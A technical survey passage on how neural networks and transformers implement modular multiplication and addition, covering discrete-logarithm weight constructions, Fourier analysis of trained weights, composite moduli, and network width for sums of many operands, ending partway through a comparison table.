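The formula contains discrete logarithms, which are hard to compute for large primes. The Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a method for agreeing on a secret key over an open line, relies on this difficulty. The network never computes a logarithm. Whoever sets the weights must already know all p − 1 logarithms, and each periodic unit stores a cosine for every one of them. A one-hot input selects the stored entry. The readout stores the reverse table, from logarithms back to numbers.

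For a small prime, the table is easy to make by repeatedly multiplying by g and recording each result with its exponent. At p = 97, this takes fewer than 100 multiplications. For a 2,048-bit prime, a common size for Diffie–Hellman, the table would need roughly 10⁶¹⁶ entries, and so would a single one-hot vector.

Training doesn't solve this problem, because a network that learns multiplication from examples still has a separate column for every number and can't learn the right column for a number that never appears in its training pairs. The formula shows how a network can multiply using a table of logarithms, but it gives no method for finding logarithms at cryptographic sizes.

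### Changing the primitive root

Most primes have several primitive roots, and each gives a different table of logarithms. The formula works with any of them. For p = 97, both 5 and 21 are primitive roots, and 21 is 5⁵ modulo 97. If a number is 21 to the power t, it is also 5 to the power 5t, so

$$\log_5 n = 5\log_{21}n \ \bmod 96$$

A wave with frequency k in the logarithm to base 5 is therefore the same list of weights as a wave with frequency 5k in the logarithm to base 21. Frequency 1 becomes 5, and frequency 20 becomes 100, which is 4 modulo 96. Since 5 and 96 have no common factor, multiplying by 5 only rearranges the 96 frequencies. A network with a full set of frequencies has the same hidden units with either base, but in a different order.

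The IPR doesn't change either, because it depends on the strengths of the Fourier coefficients, not their positions. The number of strong frequencies in a trained network therefore doesn't depend on g, but the frequencies themselves can be compared between networks only if researchers use the same primitive root. The exception is the frequency (p − 1)/2, whose wave alternates between two values and separates squares from non-squares whichever root is used. This frequency has no mirror frequency, so its wave has an IPR of 1 under the full Fourier transform, while most other cosines have 1/2.

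### Composite moduli

If the modulus is composite, some nonzero numbers have no inverse, and the invertible ones may not have a primitive root. Modulo 8, the invertible numbers are 1, 3, 5 and 7, and each squares to 1, so none has more than two different powers. *Multiplicative group of integers modulo n*, an entry in the group theory wiki Groupprops, describes the general case. The invertible numbers form a product of cyclic groups, so each has a list of logarithms, each with its own modulus.

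Modulo 8, every invertible number is $3^s5^t$, with s and t equal to 0 or 1. For example, 7 is 3 × 5 = 15 modulo 8, so its logarithms are (1, 1). Multiplying two numbers adds their values of s modulo 2 and their values of t modulo 2. *Dirichlet Characters*, a text with examples in the mathematics software Sage, lists the generators that take the place of g for several moduli. It gives one generator for 25, one for 49, two for 100 and three for 200.

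The periodic weights need one frequency for each logarithm in the list. With two logarithms s and t that add modulo M₁ and M₂, an input weight becomes

$$A\cos\!\Bigl(2\pi\Bigl(\frac{k_1s}{M_1}+\frac{k_2t}{M_2}\Bigr)+\varphi\Bigr)$$

The angles still add, so the same derivation applies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves a more general result for two-layer networks with squaring and any finite group in which the order of the operands doesn't matter. In these networks, evenly spread frequencies and phases cancel the unwanted terms and give the right answer the highest score.

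This covers only products of invertible numbers, which can be a small part of the multiplication table. Only 40 of the 100 numbers modulo 100 are invertible, so both numbers are invertible in just 16% of pairs. The other nonzero numbers are zero divisors, meaning that each gives 0 when multiplied by some nonzero number, as in 2 × 3 modulo 6. A single extra unit for 0 doesn't handle them.

Hewitt and Zuckerman (1960), in *The Multiplicative Semigroup of Integers Modulo m*, worked out how all the numbers modulo m, not just the invertible ones, behave under multiplication. Modulo 6, the numbers split into four groups: {1, 5}, {2, 4}, {3} and {0}. In {2, 4}, the number 4 acts as the identity, since 4 × 2 = 8 = 2. They also counted the functions χ that satisfy χ(xy) = χ(x)χ(y) for all x and y. These functions replace the waves in the logarithm. Modulo 6 there are six of them, as many as there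 are numbers. Because they are linearly independent, six are enough to build every score as a weighted sum. The same is true for every modulus that isn't divisible by the square of a prime.

Modulo 4, there are four numbers but only three such functions, and each has the same value at 2 and 0. Both 2 × 2 and 2 × 2 × 2 are 0 modulo 4, so χ(2)² = χ(2)³, and χ(2) must be 0 or 1. Therefore χ(0) = χ(2)² = χ(2). A network built only from these functions would produce the same scores for 1 × 2 and 1 × 0, so it needs additional units to distinguish 2 from 0.

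## What networks trained on multiplication learn

The discrete-log formula proves that a two-layer network can multiply modulo a prime, but training might still lead to a different solution. Of the first two studies of trained networks, one found clean waves in the weights and the other found every frequency at once. Most of this apparent disagreement arises because the researchers listed the numbers in different orders before taking a Fourier transform.

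### A two-layer network with 500 hidden units

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* trains the two-layer network with quadratic activations to compute n₁n₂ modulo 97. The network has 500 hidden units and is trained on half of the 9,409 pairs, using Adam with strong weight decay. It groks, and its average IPR rises throughout training.

Since the researchers measured IPR with the numbers in logarithmic order, this is good evidence that the trained units' weights are waves in the discrete logarithm. But it doesn't confirm the whole formula. IPR is computed for each weight vector separately, so it would be just as high if a unit's three vectors had different frequencies. The researchers also don't report the phases of the trained units, or whether one of the units is dedicated to detecting zeros.

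### A spectrum with every frequency

Furuta and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs at p = 97 and analysed its weights with the numbers in ordinary order. After training on addition, the input table had a few strong frequencies. After training on multiplication, both the input table and the output map had all 48 frequencies at about equal strength, and cosine waves were stronger than sine waves. They found broadly the same pattern at p = 59 and p = 113.

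They also tracked two measures during training. Fourier frequency density is the share of waves that are more than half as strong as the strongest wave of their type (cosine or sine). Fourier coefficient ratio compares the two types at each frequency and is 1 if they are equally strong. In the input table, the density fell as the network grokked addition, while the ratio stayed high. For multiplication, the density stayed at 1.0 and the ratio fell. Multiplication seemed to need a different and less orderly method than addition.

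### Four frequencies in logarithmic order

Nguyen presented his analysis at a workshop on mechanistic interpretability in 2026. He trained a similar transformer on 30% of the pairs of nonzero numbers modulo 113. It had memorised these pairs by about epoch 500 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The test loss fell to nearly zero between epochs 9,000 and 14,000, and the network reached 100% accuracy on the unseen pairs. He then analysed the same weights twice, in ordinary order and in order of the discrete logarithm:

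| Measure | Ordinary order | Logarithmic order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the input table | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Effective number of frequencies, out of 56 | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Frequencies more than 5 times as strong as the median | 0 | 4 |
| Hidden units with over 85% of their strength at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |
| Average share of a unit's strongest frequency | 5% | 93% |

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 if one of them has nearly all the strength. Nguyen labels the second row "Inverse Participation Ratio", but his values must be the reciprocal of the IPR defined earlier, since they are greater than 1 and fall as the spectrum becomes sparser. Under the earlier definition, the IPRs are about 0.02 and 0.24.

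The four strong frequencies are 2, 8, 47 and 56. According to his derivation, the score of an answer c is approximately a weighted sum of four cosines:

$$\sum_{k\in\{2,8,47,56\}}A_k\cos\!\Bigl(\tfrac{2\pi k}{112}\bigl(\log_g a+\log_g b-\log_g c\bigr)\Bigr)$$

All four cosines are 1 for the right answer. Nguyen attributes the low scores of the wrong answers to the frequencies being incommensurate, but 2, 8 and 56 are all even. The logarithms of c and −c differ by 56, so a wave with an even frequency has the same value at both. With only these three frequencies, every right answer would tie with its negative. Frequency 47 breaks the tie because its cosine is −1 for the negative. If all four waves have equal weight, the right answer scores 4 and the best wrong answer scores 3.13.

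In follow-up experiments with ten primes from 59 to 113, Nguyen found between four and seven strong frequencies for each prime. He also retrained the network at p = 113 from different random starting points and reports the same mechanism in about 80% of runs, although the frequencies varied. He calls the mechanism universal, but 80% is too low to support that claim. He doesn't give the number of runs or describe the remaining ones, which may have failed to grok or learned something else.

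### Why the same weights look dense and sparse

A wave in the logarithm is easiest to analyse in complex form, which combines a cosine and a sine. For a frequency k from 1 to p − 2, define

$$\chi(n)=e^{2\pi i k\log_g n/(p-1)}\quad(n\neq0),\qquad \chi(0)=0$$

Because logarithms add, χ(mn) = χ(m)χ(n). Mathematicians call a function with this property a multiplicative character. Its ordinary Fourier coefficient at the frequency ν is

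$$F(\nu)=\sum_{n=1}^{p-1}\chi(n)\,e^{-2\pi i\nu n/p}$$

If ν is not 0, the product m = νn takes every nonzero value exactly once as n does. Replacing χ(n) by χ(m)/χ(ν) gives

$$F(\nu)=\frac{1}{\chi(\nu)}\sum_{m=1}^{p-1}\chi(m)\,e^{-2\pi i m/p}=\frac{F(1)}{\chi(\nu)}$$

Since χ(ν) has absolute value 1, F(ν) has the same size at every nonzero frequency. To find this size, we can use the rule that the squared coefficients add up to p times the squared entries, which is p(p − 1). Frequency 0 gets nothing because the values of χ sum to 0. Each of the other p − 1 frequencies therefore gets p, and

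$$|F(\nu)|=\sqrt p$$

This sum is called a Gauss sum. For p = 5, g = 2 and k = 2, the character has the values 1, −1, −1 and 1 at the numbers 1 to 4. In the logarithmic order 1, 2, 4, 3, these become 1, −1, 1, −1, a perfect wave. In ordinary order, the Fourier coefficient at frequency 1 is

$$0.309+0.809+0.809+0.309=2.236=\sqrt5$$

and at frequency 2 it is −2.236. One frequency in logarithmic order has become all of them at equal strength.

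The coefficients of a real cosine with a single phase are less even. They vary between 0 and √p, so the cosine's IPR in ordinary order is about 1.5/p rather than 1/p. A transformer's input table contains each wave many times with different phases, so the variations largely average out.

Conversely, the input table of an addition network would have a dense spectrum in logarithmic order. A dense spectrum in one order therefore doesn't show that the network uses a complicated method. Logarithmic order also doesn't make arbitrary weights look sparse, because the only free choice is the primitive root, which doesn't affect how sparse the spectrum is.

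Nguyen used waves with a period of 112 for the ordinary order because his table has 112 rows. Waves modulo 113 have a period of 113, and the Gauss sum is exact only for those waves. The difference hardly affects his comparison, since his spectrum was nearly flat.

He claims that earlier researchers analysed their networks' weights in numerical order. This is true of Furuta and colleagues, whose published code uses the numbers 0 to 96 in sequence, but not of *Grokking Modular Polynomials*.

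Nguyen's four frequencies differ from the dense formula in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* for a different reason. The formula uses all frequencies, but only one in each hidden unit, so a network built from it has the highest possible IPR even though its weights as a whole have a dense spectrum in either order. Nguyen instead measured the spectrum of the entire input table, and found that a transformer can multiply with only about four frequencies in total.

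### The cosine bias

Furuta and colleagues found stronger cosines than sines, which the Gauss sum doesn't explain but the characters may. The logarithm of −1 is (p − 1)/2, so χ(−1) is 1 for even k and −1 for odd k. A character with an even k therefore has the same value at n and −n, and its ordinary Fourier transform contains only cosines, while a character with an odd k gives only sines. A network in which even frequencies happen to dominate would show a cosine bias.

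This is a conjecture, because nobody has published the logarithmic frequencies of those networks. In Nguyen's network, three of the four frequencies are even. If all four had equal strength, cosines would be √3 (about 1.7) times as strong as sines in the ordinary spectrum. The bias could never be complete, because a network with only even frequencies can't distinguish c from −c. The conjecture also doesn't explain why the bias favours cosines at several primes, since random frequencies would give some networks a sine bias.

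The number 0 could also explain the cosine bias. Furuta and colleagues included it in their training data, and it needs an entry unlike all the others. A single large entry at 0 has a Fourier transform with equal cosines at every frequency and no sines, so it would produce the bias every time. But to contribute as much as the waves, the vector for 0 would need to be about √97 (roughly ten) times as long as a typical vector for another number.

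An experiment without 0 could help decide between the two. Nguyen's network would suit this, but he reports only the combined strength of cosines and sines. The separate strengths would have to come from waves with a period of 113, because a period of 112 mixes the two types.

### Exchanging parts between addition and multiplication

If networks multiply by adding logarithms, multiplication and addition should need different input and output tables but the same computation between them. Furuta and colleagues ran an experiment that tests this, although they interpreted it without logarithms. They took a transformer that had grokked one operation, froze everything except the input and output tables, and trained new tables for the other operation. The frozen part of a multiplication network sped up the learning of addition, and vice versa.

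The transformer failed to learn multiplication, even from 90% of the pairs, when its input table was taken from an addition network and frozen. It did learn multiplication when the frozen table contained random numbers.

The likely reason is that 97 random vectors with 128 entries each are linearly independent, so the next layer can turn them into any table, including waves in the logarithm. The vectors from an addition network contain only a few frequencies. A wave in the logarithm requires all 48, and a linear layer cannot restore the missing ones.

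### Composite moduli

In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on full multiplication tables, including 0, for the moduli 113, 143, 154 and 165. The last three are composite but have no repeated prime factor. Hewitt and Zuckerman's work showed that for such moduli, the numbers split into classes, each with its own identity element. All members of a class have the same greatest common divisor with the modulus.

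Modulo 15, one class is {3, 6, 9, 12}, with 6 as its identity. The powers of 3 are 3, 9, 12 and 6, so these four numbers have the logarithms 1, 2, 3 and 0, which add modulo 4. To multiply 4 by 3, we first move 4 into the class by multiplying it by 6, which gives 24, or 9 modulo 15. The logarithms of 9 and 3 add up to 3, which is the logarithm of 12, so the answer is 12.

Chen and colleagues describe the modulus 165 in most detail. It has eight classes, each with 1 to 80 members. With the numbers in ordinary order, the spectrum of the input table was hard to interpret. The researchers then separated the classes and sorted each by its logarithms. Among the 80 invertible numbers, 8 of 79 possible frequencies accounted for 97% of the strength. In four other classes, 4 to 7 frequencies accounted for 94% to 99%. The classes also shared frequencies, so the network didn't learn each class from scratch.

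They then calculated the scores these few frequencies should produce and compared them with the network's actual scores. The calculated scores explained 71% of the variation for products of two invertible numbers and between 76% and 99% for the six other combinations they report. So a good part of the network's calculation for invertible numbers remains unexplained.

One attention head, a component that moves information from the operands to the position of the answer, seemed to sort products by class. But this sorting doesn't require attention, because a version of the network without attention generalised faster and just as well. The researchers call their evidence only correlational, since they didn't remove or alter any components to see whether the answers changed. Nguyen's analysis has the same limitation.

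*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* reports a related result for invertible numbers. Its main example is adding pairs of numbers componentwise, one component modulo 3 and the other modulo 5, which has the same form as adding two logarithms with different moduli. In a two-layer network with 1,024 hidden units, each unit learned a single pair of frequencies. The training data contained every possible input, so this experiment doesn't test generalisation.

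### Numbers written in digits

One-hot inputs limit a network to small moduli, so researchers interested in cryptography write numbers as sequences of digits. A network can then receive a number that never appeared in training, but it no longer has a separate table entry for each number where it could store a logarithm.

*SALSA* (2022), a study of attacks on lattice cryptography, trained one-layer transformers to multiply by a fixed secret number s modulo q. With numbers written in base 81, the transformers reached high accuracy for moduli of up to 22 bits, or about 4 million. But they needed between 10q and 50q training examples for a function with only q possible inputs. If the examples are uniformly random, 10q of them leave out only about one input in 22,000. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the transformers can multiply numbers they haven't seen.

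In *Machine learning for modular multiplication*, Lauter, Li and colleagues (2024) tested networks directly on unseen inputs. They also fixed s and trained transformers with primes from 83 to 293, writing the numbers in small bases such as 7, 8, 9 and 11. At p = 83, the networks memorised all the training examples, but for larger primes training accuracy fell to about 40–60%. Accuracy on unseen inputs was mostly 0%.

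The wrong answers differed from the right ones by an average of between 0.30p and 0.33p. Two random numbers below p differ by p/3 on average, so the networks did hardly better than guessing.

This is consistent with the success of one-hot networks. With s fixed, there are at most 97 different examples for a modulus of 97, compared with 9,409 when both operands vary. When both vary, each number appears in many training pairs, which together determine its place in the logarithmic order, whereas with s fixed it appears only once.

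Lauter and colleagues also tried circular regression, a method without a neural network. It starts with a guess t for the secret and uses gradient descent to adjust t until at matches the observed products. Both are treated as angles on a circle, and without errors in the data the loss is

$$-\sum_a\cos\!\Bigl(\tfrac{2\pi a}{p}(s-t)\Bigr)$$

As in the addition formula, these cosines sum to p for the right guess and to 0 for every wrong whole number. This makes the search difficult here, because a close guess has no lower loss than a distant one. The slope at whole numbers points towards s, but it becomes less reliable with small samples and errors in the data.

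The researchers tested seven primes p up to 222,553, with 20 secrets for each prime and at most p steps per run. The method found the secret in 99 of 140 runs (71%), while guessing a random number at each step would succeed in about 63% of runs. They conclude that the method offers no consistent, significant improvement over trying every possible secret.

*Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023) trained transformers on modular multiplication in which both operands varied, using the moduli 100, 101, 128 and 1000. The transformers learned to multiply modulo 101 for numbers as long as those in training but consistently failed on longer ones.

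*Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks* (2024) shows how to calculate how often a network would be right if it ignored all digits beyond the length it was trained on. For a modulus of 100 or 1000, ignoring them doesn't reduce accuracy as long as the network uses the last two or three digits, respectively, because the others don't affect the answer. For a modulus of 101, every digit affects the answer, so such a network would be right only about 1% of the time.

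*Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) studies powers instead of products and reports signs of grokking. The largest moduli in these multiplication experiments are the 22-bit ones in *SALSA*, which are far smaller than those used in cryptography.

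## Sums of many operands

The cosine weights for addition also work for three or more numbers. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* gives a formula for sums of S operands, each with a nonzero coefficient of its own:

$$c_1n_1+c_2n_2+\dots+c_Sn_S \bmod p$$

The network still has one hidden layer, but each extra operand multiplies the required width by more than six. Better phases, a different activation function or more layers reduce this growth in width, in some cases to almost nothing.

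### The weights

Each operand has its own table of input weights. A hidden unit adds the S weights that the operands select and raises the total to the power S, where the two-operand network squares it:

$$f_q(n_1,\dots,n_S)=\sum_{k=1}^{N}W_{qk}\Bigl(U^{(1)}_{kn_1}+\dots+U^{(S)}_{kn_S}\Bigr)^S$$

The weights in *Grokking Modular Polynomials* are

$$U^{(s)}_{kn}=A\cos\!\Bigl(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}c_sn+\psi^{(s)}_k\Bigr),\qquad W_{qk}=A\cos\!\Bigl(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}q+\sum_{s=1}^{S}\psi^{(s)}_k\Bigr),\qquad A=\Bigl(\frac{2^S}{N\cdot S!}\Bigr)^{1/(S+1)}$$

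The input phases are independent and uniformly random, and the readout phase is their sum. The coefficients require no extra width because they only rearrange the columns used for plain addition. For S = 2, the amplitude is $(2/N)^{1/3}$, as before.

To find the term that survives, write $\theta_s$ for the angle in the input cosine of operand s and z for the angle in the readout. When we multiply out $(\cos\theta_1+\dots+\cos\theta_S)^S$, the product of all S different cosines appears S! times, once for each order of the factors. Multiplying two cosines gives two waves, each with half the strength. Multiplying S cosines takes S − 1 such steps, so the wave $\cos(\theta_1+\dots+\theta_S)$ has the weight $1/2^{S-1}$ in each product. The readout halves it once more, which leaves

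$$\frac{S!}{2^S}\cos(\theta_1+\dots+\theta_S-z)$$

For three operands, the weight is 6 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 3/4. The random phases cancel only in this term. Its sum over N units, multiplied by $A^{S+1}$, must give the right answer a score of 1, which determines A.

With the operands 4, 5 and 6, the sum 2n₁ + n₂ + 3n₃ is 8 + 5 + 18 = 31, so the right answer modulo 7 is 3. For q = 3, the difference 31 − 3 = 28 is a multiple of 7, so the seven cosines of a full set of frequencies add up to 7. For q = 4, the difference is 27, which is not a multiple of 7, so the cosines add up to 0.

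A lower power would not work at any width. Squaring a sum of three weights produces only terms that depend on one or two of the operands. As an operand missing from a term runs through its p values, the right answer runs through all p answers. Averaged over the whole table, the score of the right answer would therefore equal the average score of all answers, which is impossible if the right answer always has the highest score. The same argument applies to any S, so a network with a polynomial activation function needs at least the power S.

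The paper mentions that the formula also extends to products of many numbers, but doesn't write out this version. The periodic units then add S discrete logarithms modulo p − 1, and the unit for 0 still responds only if at least one operand is 0.

### Why the width grows exponentially

The paper explains the growing width by the number of unwanted terms, which increases exponentially with S while the readout suppresses them only by a factor of 1/N. The noise can also be calculated directly. Let X be a sum of S cosines with independent random phases. Over a full set of frequencies, the noise in a wrong score has the variance

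$$\frac{1}{2N}\left[\Bigl(\frac{2^S}{S!}\Bigr)^2\,\mathrm{E}\bigl[X^{2S}\bigr]-1\right]$$

where E stands for the average over the phases. For two operands, E[X⁴] is 9/4, and the formula gives 4/N, as it should. For three operands, E[X⁶] is about 29.1, and for four, E[X⁸] is about 743. The last column below shows the width at which the noise is as low as with 500 units and two operands:

| Operands S | Weight of the wanted term, S!/2^S | Noise variance times N | Width for the same noise |
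|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 500 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 25.3 | 3,200 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 165 | 20,600 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 1,119 | 140,000 |
| 6 | 11.25 | 7,885 | 986,000 |

Each additional operand multiplies the width by a factor that rises from 6.3 to 7.0 in this table and approaches about 8.4 for very long sums. The width grows this quickly because raising a sum of cosines to a high power produces large outliers. With four operands, the four cosines in a unit occasionally add to nearly 4, and the fourth power of that sum is almost 256. The wanted term in the same unit never exceeds 1.5, so the network needs a great many units to average out the outliers.

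A network can tolerate more noise when the modulus is small, because there are fewer wrong answers to confuse with the right one. At p = 23, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 should be low enough for the network to get nearly all sums right. Reaching that level takes about 100 units for two operands, 630 for three and 4,100 for four.

The researchers tested their formula at this modulus on 10,000 randomly chosen sums, using the best of ten random draws of the phases. The formula reached 100% accuracy with enough units, and the necessary width rose steadily on a logarithmic scale with the number of operands, which is consistent with exponential growth. Picking the best draw makes narrow networks look somewhat better than they would with a typical draw.

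### A trained network with four operands

The same researchers also trained a network with 5,000 hidden units to compute n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + n₄ modulo 11. They trained on half of the 14,641 possible sums, using Adam with strong weight decay. The network grokked, its average IPR rose throughout training, and the final distribution of IPR values showed clearly periodic units.

This network was also wide enough for the formula to work. With 5,000 random-phase units, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.18, and there are only ten wrong answers. The experiment therefore shows that training finds periodic weights for four operands, but not that it needs fewer units than the formula. As with multiplication, high IPR values alone don't confirm the shared frequencies or the phase rule.

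### Choosing the phases instead of drawing them

Random phases cancel only approximately. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, found phases that cancel exactly. Their network has the same structure, with a separate input table for each of its k operands and the power k as its activation function. It needs

$$2^{2k-2}(p-1)$$

hidden units, which is four times as many for each additional operand.

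The construction starts from the wave $\cos(\theta_1+\dots+\theta_k-z)$ for a single frequency. The addition rules for sine and cosine turn it into $2^k$ products, each containing one sine or cosine for every operand and one for the answer. A hidden unit can't multiply, but it can add and take powers. For two factors, the identity

$$xy=\tfrac14\bigl[(x+y)^2-(x-y)^2\bigr]$$

produces a product from two squares. The general identity writes a product of k factors as a combination of $2^{k-1}$ different kth powers, and each power is one hidden unit. This makes $2^k\cdot2^{k-1}=2^{2k-1}$ units per frequency. Mirror frequencies give the same cosine, so only (p − 1)/2 frequencies are necessary.

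With four operands and p = 97, the exact network has 6,144 units and no noise, whereas a network with random phases still has noise of 0.09 with 20,600 units. The comparison is less favourable to the exact network for two operands, where it has 384 units but random phases already give 99.97% accuracy with 128.

Li and colleagues mainly wanted to know which weights training should prefer. For this they used the margin, which is the score of the right answer minus the highest wrong score, taken at the input where this difference is smallest. Larger weights trivially increase it, so they limited the size of the weights. They first measured the length of each unit's complete weight vector, $\lVert\theta_i\rVert$, and then required

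$$\Bigl(\sum_i\lVert\theta_i\rVert^{k+1}\Bigr)^{1/(k+1)}\le1$$

If the network has at least $2^{2k-2}(p-1)$ units, the largest possible margin is

$$\frac{k!}{p-1}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{p^{\,k-1}\,(2k+2)^{k+1}}}$$

They proved that in a network with this margin, every unit has cosine weights with a single frequency and a readout phase equal to the sum of its input phases, and every frequency occurs in at least one unit. The formula follows the same rules. The theorem doesn't require random phases, and the researchers note that its number of units may be higher than necessary.

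A known result for networks of this type links the largest margin to training. If the training loss includes a penalty on the size of the weights, the networks with the lowest possible loss approach the largest margin as this penalty becomes very small. This makes periodic weights the best solution for that loss, but it doesn't prove that gradient descent reaches them. The penalty in the theorem also differs from ordinary weight decay.

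Li and colleagues trained a network of 2,944 units, the width given by their theorem, to add four operands modulo p = 47. They trained it on half of the 4.9 million possible sums. After training, almost every unit had nearly all its strength at one frequency. The units were spread about evenly over the 23 frequencies, as in the construction, which assigns 128 units to each. Networks with three and five operands gave similar results. With four operands and 2,944 units, a network with random phases would have noise of about 0.24 and would probably get a few per cent of the sums wrong.

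They also found that grokking becomes weaker with more operands. In transformers trained on half of all sums, the delay between fitting the training examples and generalising shrank as the number of operands rose from two to five. But they also lowered the modulus from 97 to 31, 11 and 5 to keep the tables manageable, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more operands from that of a smaller modulus.

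Work on parity also gives reason to expect exponential growth in such networks. For p = 2, the task is parity, or deciding whether a list contains an odd number of ones. Li and colleagues cite an earlier result that a network with one hidden layer needs either exponentially many units or exponentially many training steps to learn certain parities by gradient descent.

### Two sine units

The cosine formula applies a cosine to each operand and then has to multiply the results, so it needs high powers. In *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, Huang and Li (2025) use a network that first adds the operands as angles and then applies a sine as its activation function. Two hidden units are enough for any fixed number m of operands.

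All operands use the same input table, so the network receives only how often each number occurs, not where. The two units have these weights for the number r:

$$W_{1r}=\frac{2\pi r}{p},\qquad W_{2r}=\frac{2\pi r}{p}+\frac{\pi}{2m}$$

Let y be the sum of the operands. The first unit receives 2πy/p, and its output is sin(2πy/p). The second receives the extra amount π/(2m) from each of the m operands, which makes π/2 in total, so its output is cos(2πy/p). Whenever the sum grows by p, both angles complete a full turn, and the outputs stay the same. The readout weights for the answer q are sin(2πq/p) and cos(2πq/p), and the score is

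$$\sin\tfrac{2\pi q}{p}\sin\tfrac{2\pi y}{p}+\cos\tfrac{2\pi q}{p}\cos\tfrac{2\pi y}{p}=\cos\!\Bigl(\tfrac{2\pi}{p}(y-q)\Bigr)$$

For 4 + 5 + 6 modulo 7, y is 15. The answer 1 gets a score of 1, because 15 − 1 = 14, which is a multiple of 7. Its neighbours 0 and 2 get 0.62, and the other answers get less.

If each unit can add a constant, called a bias, to its input, the same two units work for sums of any length. The first unit's bias is 0 and the second's is π/2, which replaces the share that came from each operand. Without a bias, Huang and Li give a network of about p/2 sine units that works for sums of any length, except those equal to 0 modulo p or, if p is even, to p/2 modulo p. For these sums, all the network's scores are 0.

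The weakness of two units is their small margin of $1-\cos(2\pi/p)$. At p = 97 this is 0.002, compared with 1 for a full set of frequencies. For moduli above roughly 20,000, 32-bit precision is too low to reliably separate the right score from its neighbours.

Adding a few frequencies solves this problem. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) studied scores that are sums of cosines with m randomly chosen frequencies, and proved that the m needed for a good margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They considered two operands, but their calculation depends only on the difference between an answer and the right answer, so it also covers longer sums. At p = 97, about 15 random frequencies usually keep the score of every wrong answer below half that of the right one. With two sine units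 per frequency, this takes 30 units for a sum of any length.

### What ReLU can't do

Huang and Li also proved two limits for ReLU networks with a shared input table and no bias. To add m operands exactly, such a network needs a width d of at least

$$d\ge\frac{m-p}{p+2}$$

The proof follows the sums that consist only of zeros and ones. It starts with m zeros and replaces them by ones, one at a time, so that the right answer goes up by 1 at every step and returns to 0 after p steps. Each step must reverse the order of two neighbouring scores. Along this path, the input of each hidden unit is a straight line, and ReLU can bend it at most once. With d units, the scores therefore have at most d bends between their straight sections. Steps next to a bend number at most 2d, which leaves at least m − 2d steps on straight sections. There are p pairs of neighbouring answers, and the difference between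 the scores in each pair can change sign at most once on each of the d + 1 sections. Hence

$$m-2d\le p(d+1)$$

and solving for d gives the bound.

This limit is weak in practice. If there are no more operands than the modulus, it rules out nothing, and for 811 operands at p = 97 it requires only eight units. In the other direction, Huang and Li construct a ReLU network that is certain to work, following McCracken and colleagues' template of several frequencies that together single out the answer. Its width is

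$$64\,p\,m^{m/2+2}\,4.67^m$$

which is about 760 million units for four operands at p = 97. They attribute this number to their method of proof, since trained ReLU networks manage with far fewer units. How many a ReLU network really needs is unknown.

The second limit is that a ReLU network without biases, whatever its width, cannot correctly add sums of two lengths that differ modulo p. Multiplying its input by a positive factor multiplies all its scores by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. Five ones and six ones give the same input up to a factor of 6/5, so the network gives the same answer to both, although the correct answers modulo 7 are 5 and 6. Replacing ReLU with powers would also fail, because the scores would then be multiplied by a power of the factor, which is still positive.

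A bias removes the second limit but not the first, since the unit's output still bends only once. Both limits depend on the shared input table. If each operand has its own table, changing an operand from zero to one can have a different effect at each position, so the input of a hidden unit no longer follows a straight line.

The cosine formula, by contrast, relies on separate tables with independent phases. If three operands share a table, the scores have false peaks at 2n₁ + n₂ and the five other sums of this form, each half as high as the true peak. There are smaller false peaks at 3n₁, 3n₂ and 3n₃. This extends the problem that He and colleagues found for two operands.

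### Sums longer than those in training

A shared table allows a network to add more numbers than any of its training sums contained. Huang and Li trained networks with 1,024 hidden units on sums of 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 13 and 19 numbers and tested them on sums of up to 811, at p = 53 and p = 97. With at least about 8,000 training examples, the sine networks were perfect on the training lengths and almost perfect on far longer sums. The ReLU networks had difficulty even with the training lengths, and their accuracy fell to chance on long sums.

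The ReLU networks in this comparison had no bias, so the theorem already ruled out perfect accuracy across these lengths, and the comparison doesn't show how well a ReLU network with a bias would do. Sine networks did well even without a bias, but adding one made them less sensitive to the strength of weight decay.

For sums of a fixed length, the sine networks also needed less data than ReLU networks of the same width. Huang and Li proved that a sine network of fixed width that fits its training examples generalises once the number of examples is of order $p$, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas the table of all sums has $p^m$ entries. They also trained transformers to add three numbers modulo 97, using between 4,000 and 24,000 examples, or 0.4% to 2.6% of the table. Transformers with sine activations reached high accuracy with much less data than those with ReLU or GELU, a smooth variant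 of ReLU.

This advantage comes from information the researchers put into the network by using a sine activation, which is already periodic. A network with ReLU or power activations has to build the periodicity from its input tables.

### Depth in place of width

A much simpler way to add many numbers is to add them one after another. The first network adds n₁ and n₂, the second adds n₃ to the result, and so on. Adding S numbers takes S − 1 of these two-operand networks, each with squaring as its activation function. Adding four numbers modulo 97 takes three networks of 500 units each, or 1,500 units in all.

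An adder is designed to take a one-hot vector, but the previous adder in the chain outputs a list of scores with noise in every entry. At p = 97 and a width of 500, the noise in all 97 entries together would have about 78% of the signal's power. The chain therefore needs a function between adders that pushes the highest score to about 1 and the others to about 0. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* uses such a function when it connects adders and multipliers.

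This step makes the chain easy to check. If the adder is correct for all 9,409 pairs of numbers modulo 97, then every partial sum is correct, and so are all of the more than 88 million possible sums of four numbers.

The adders can also work in parallel. To add eight numbers, four adders each add a pair, two more add the four results, and a last one adds the remaining two. This still takes seven adders, but only three layers of them. Alternatively, a single adder can add the numbers one at a time, using its last result as one of its inputs.

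| Network for four operands at p = 97 | Input tables | Activation | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine formula with random phases | separate | fourth power | 20,600 for noise of 0.09 |
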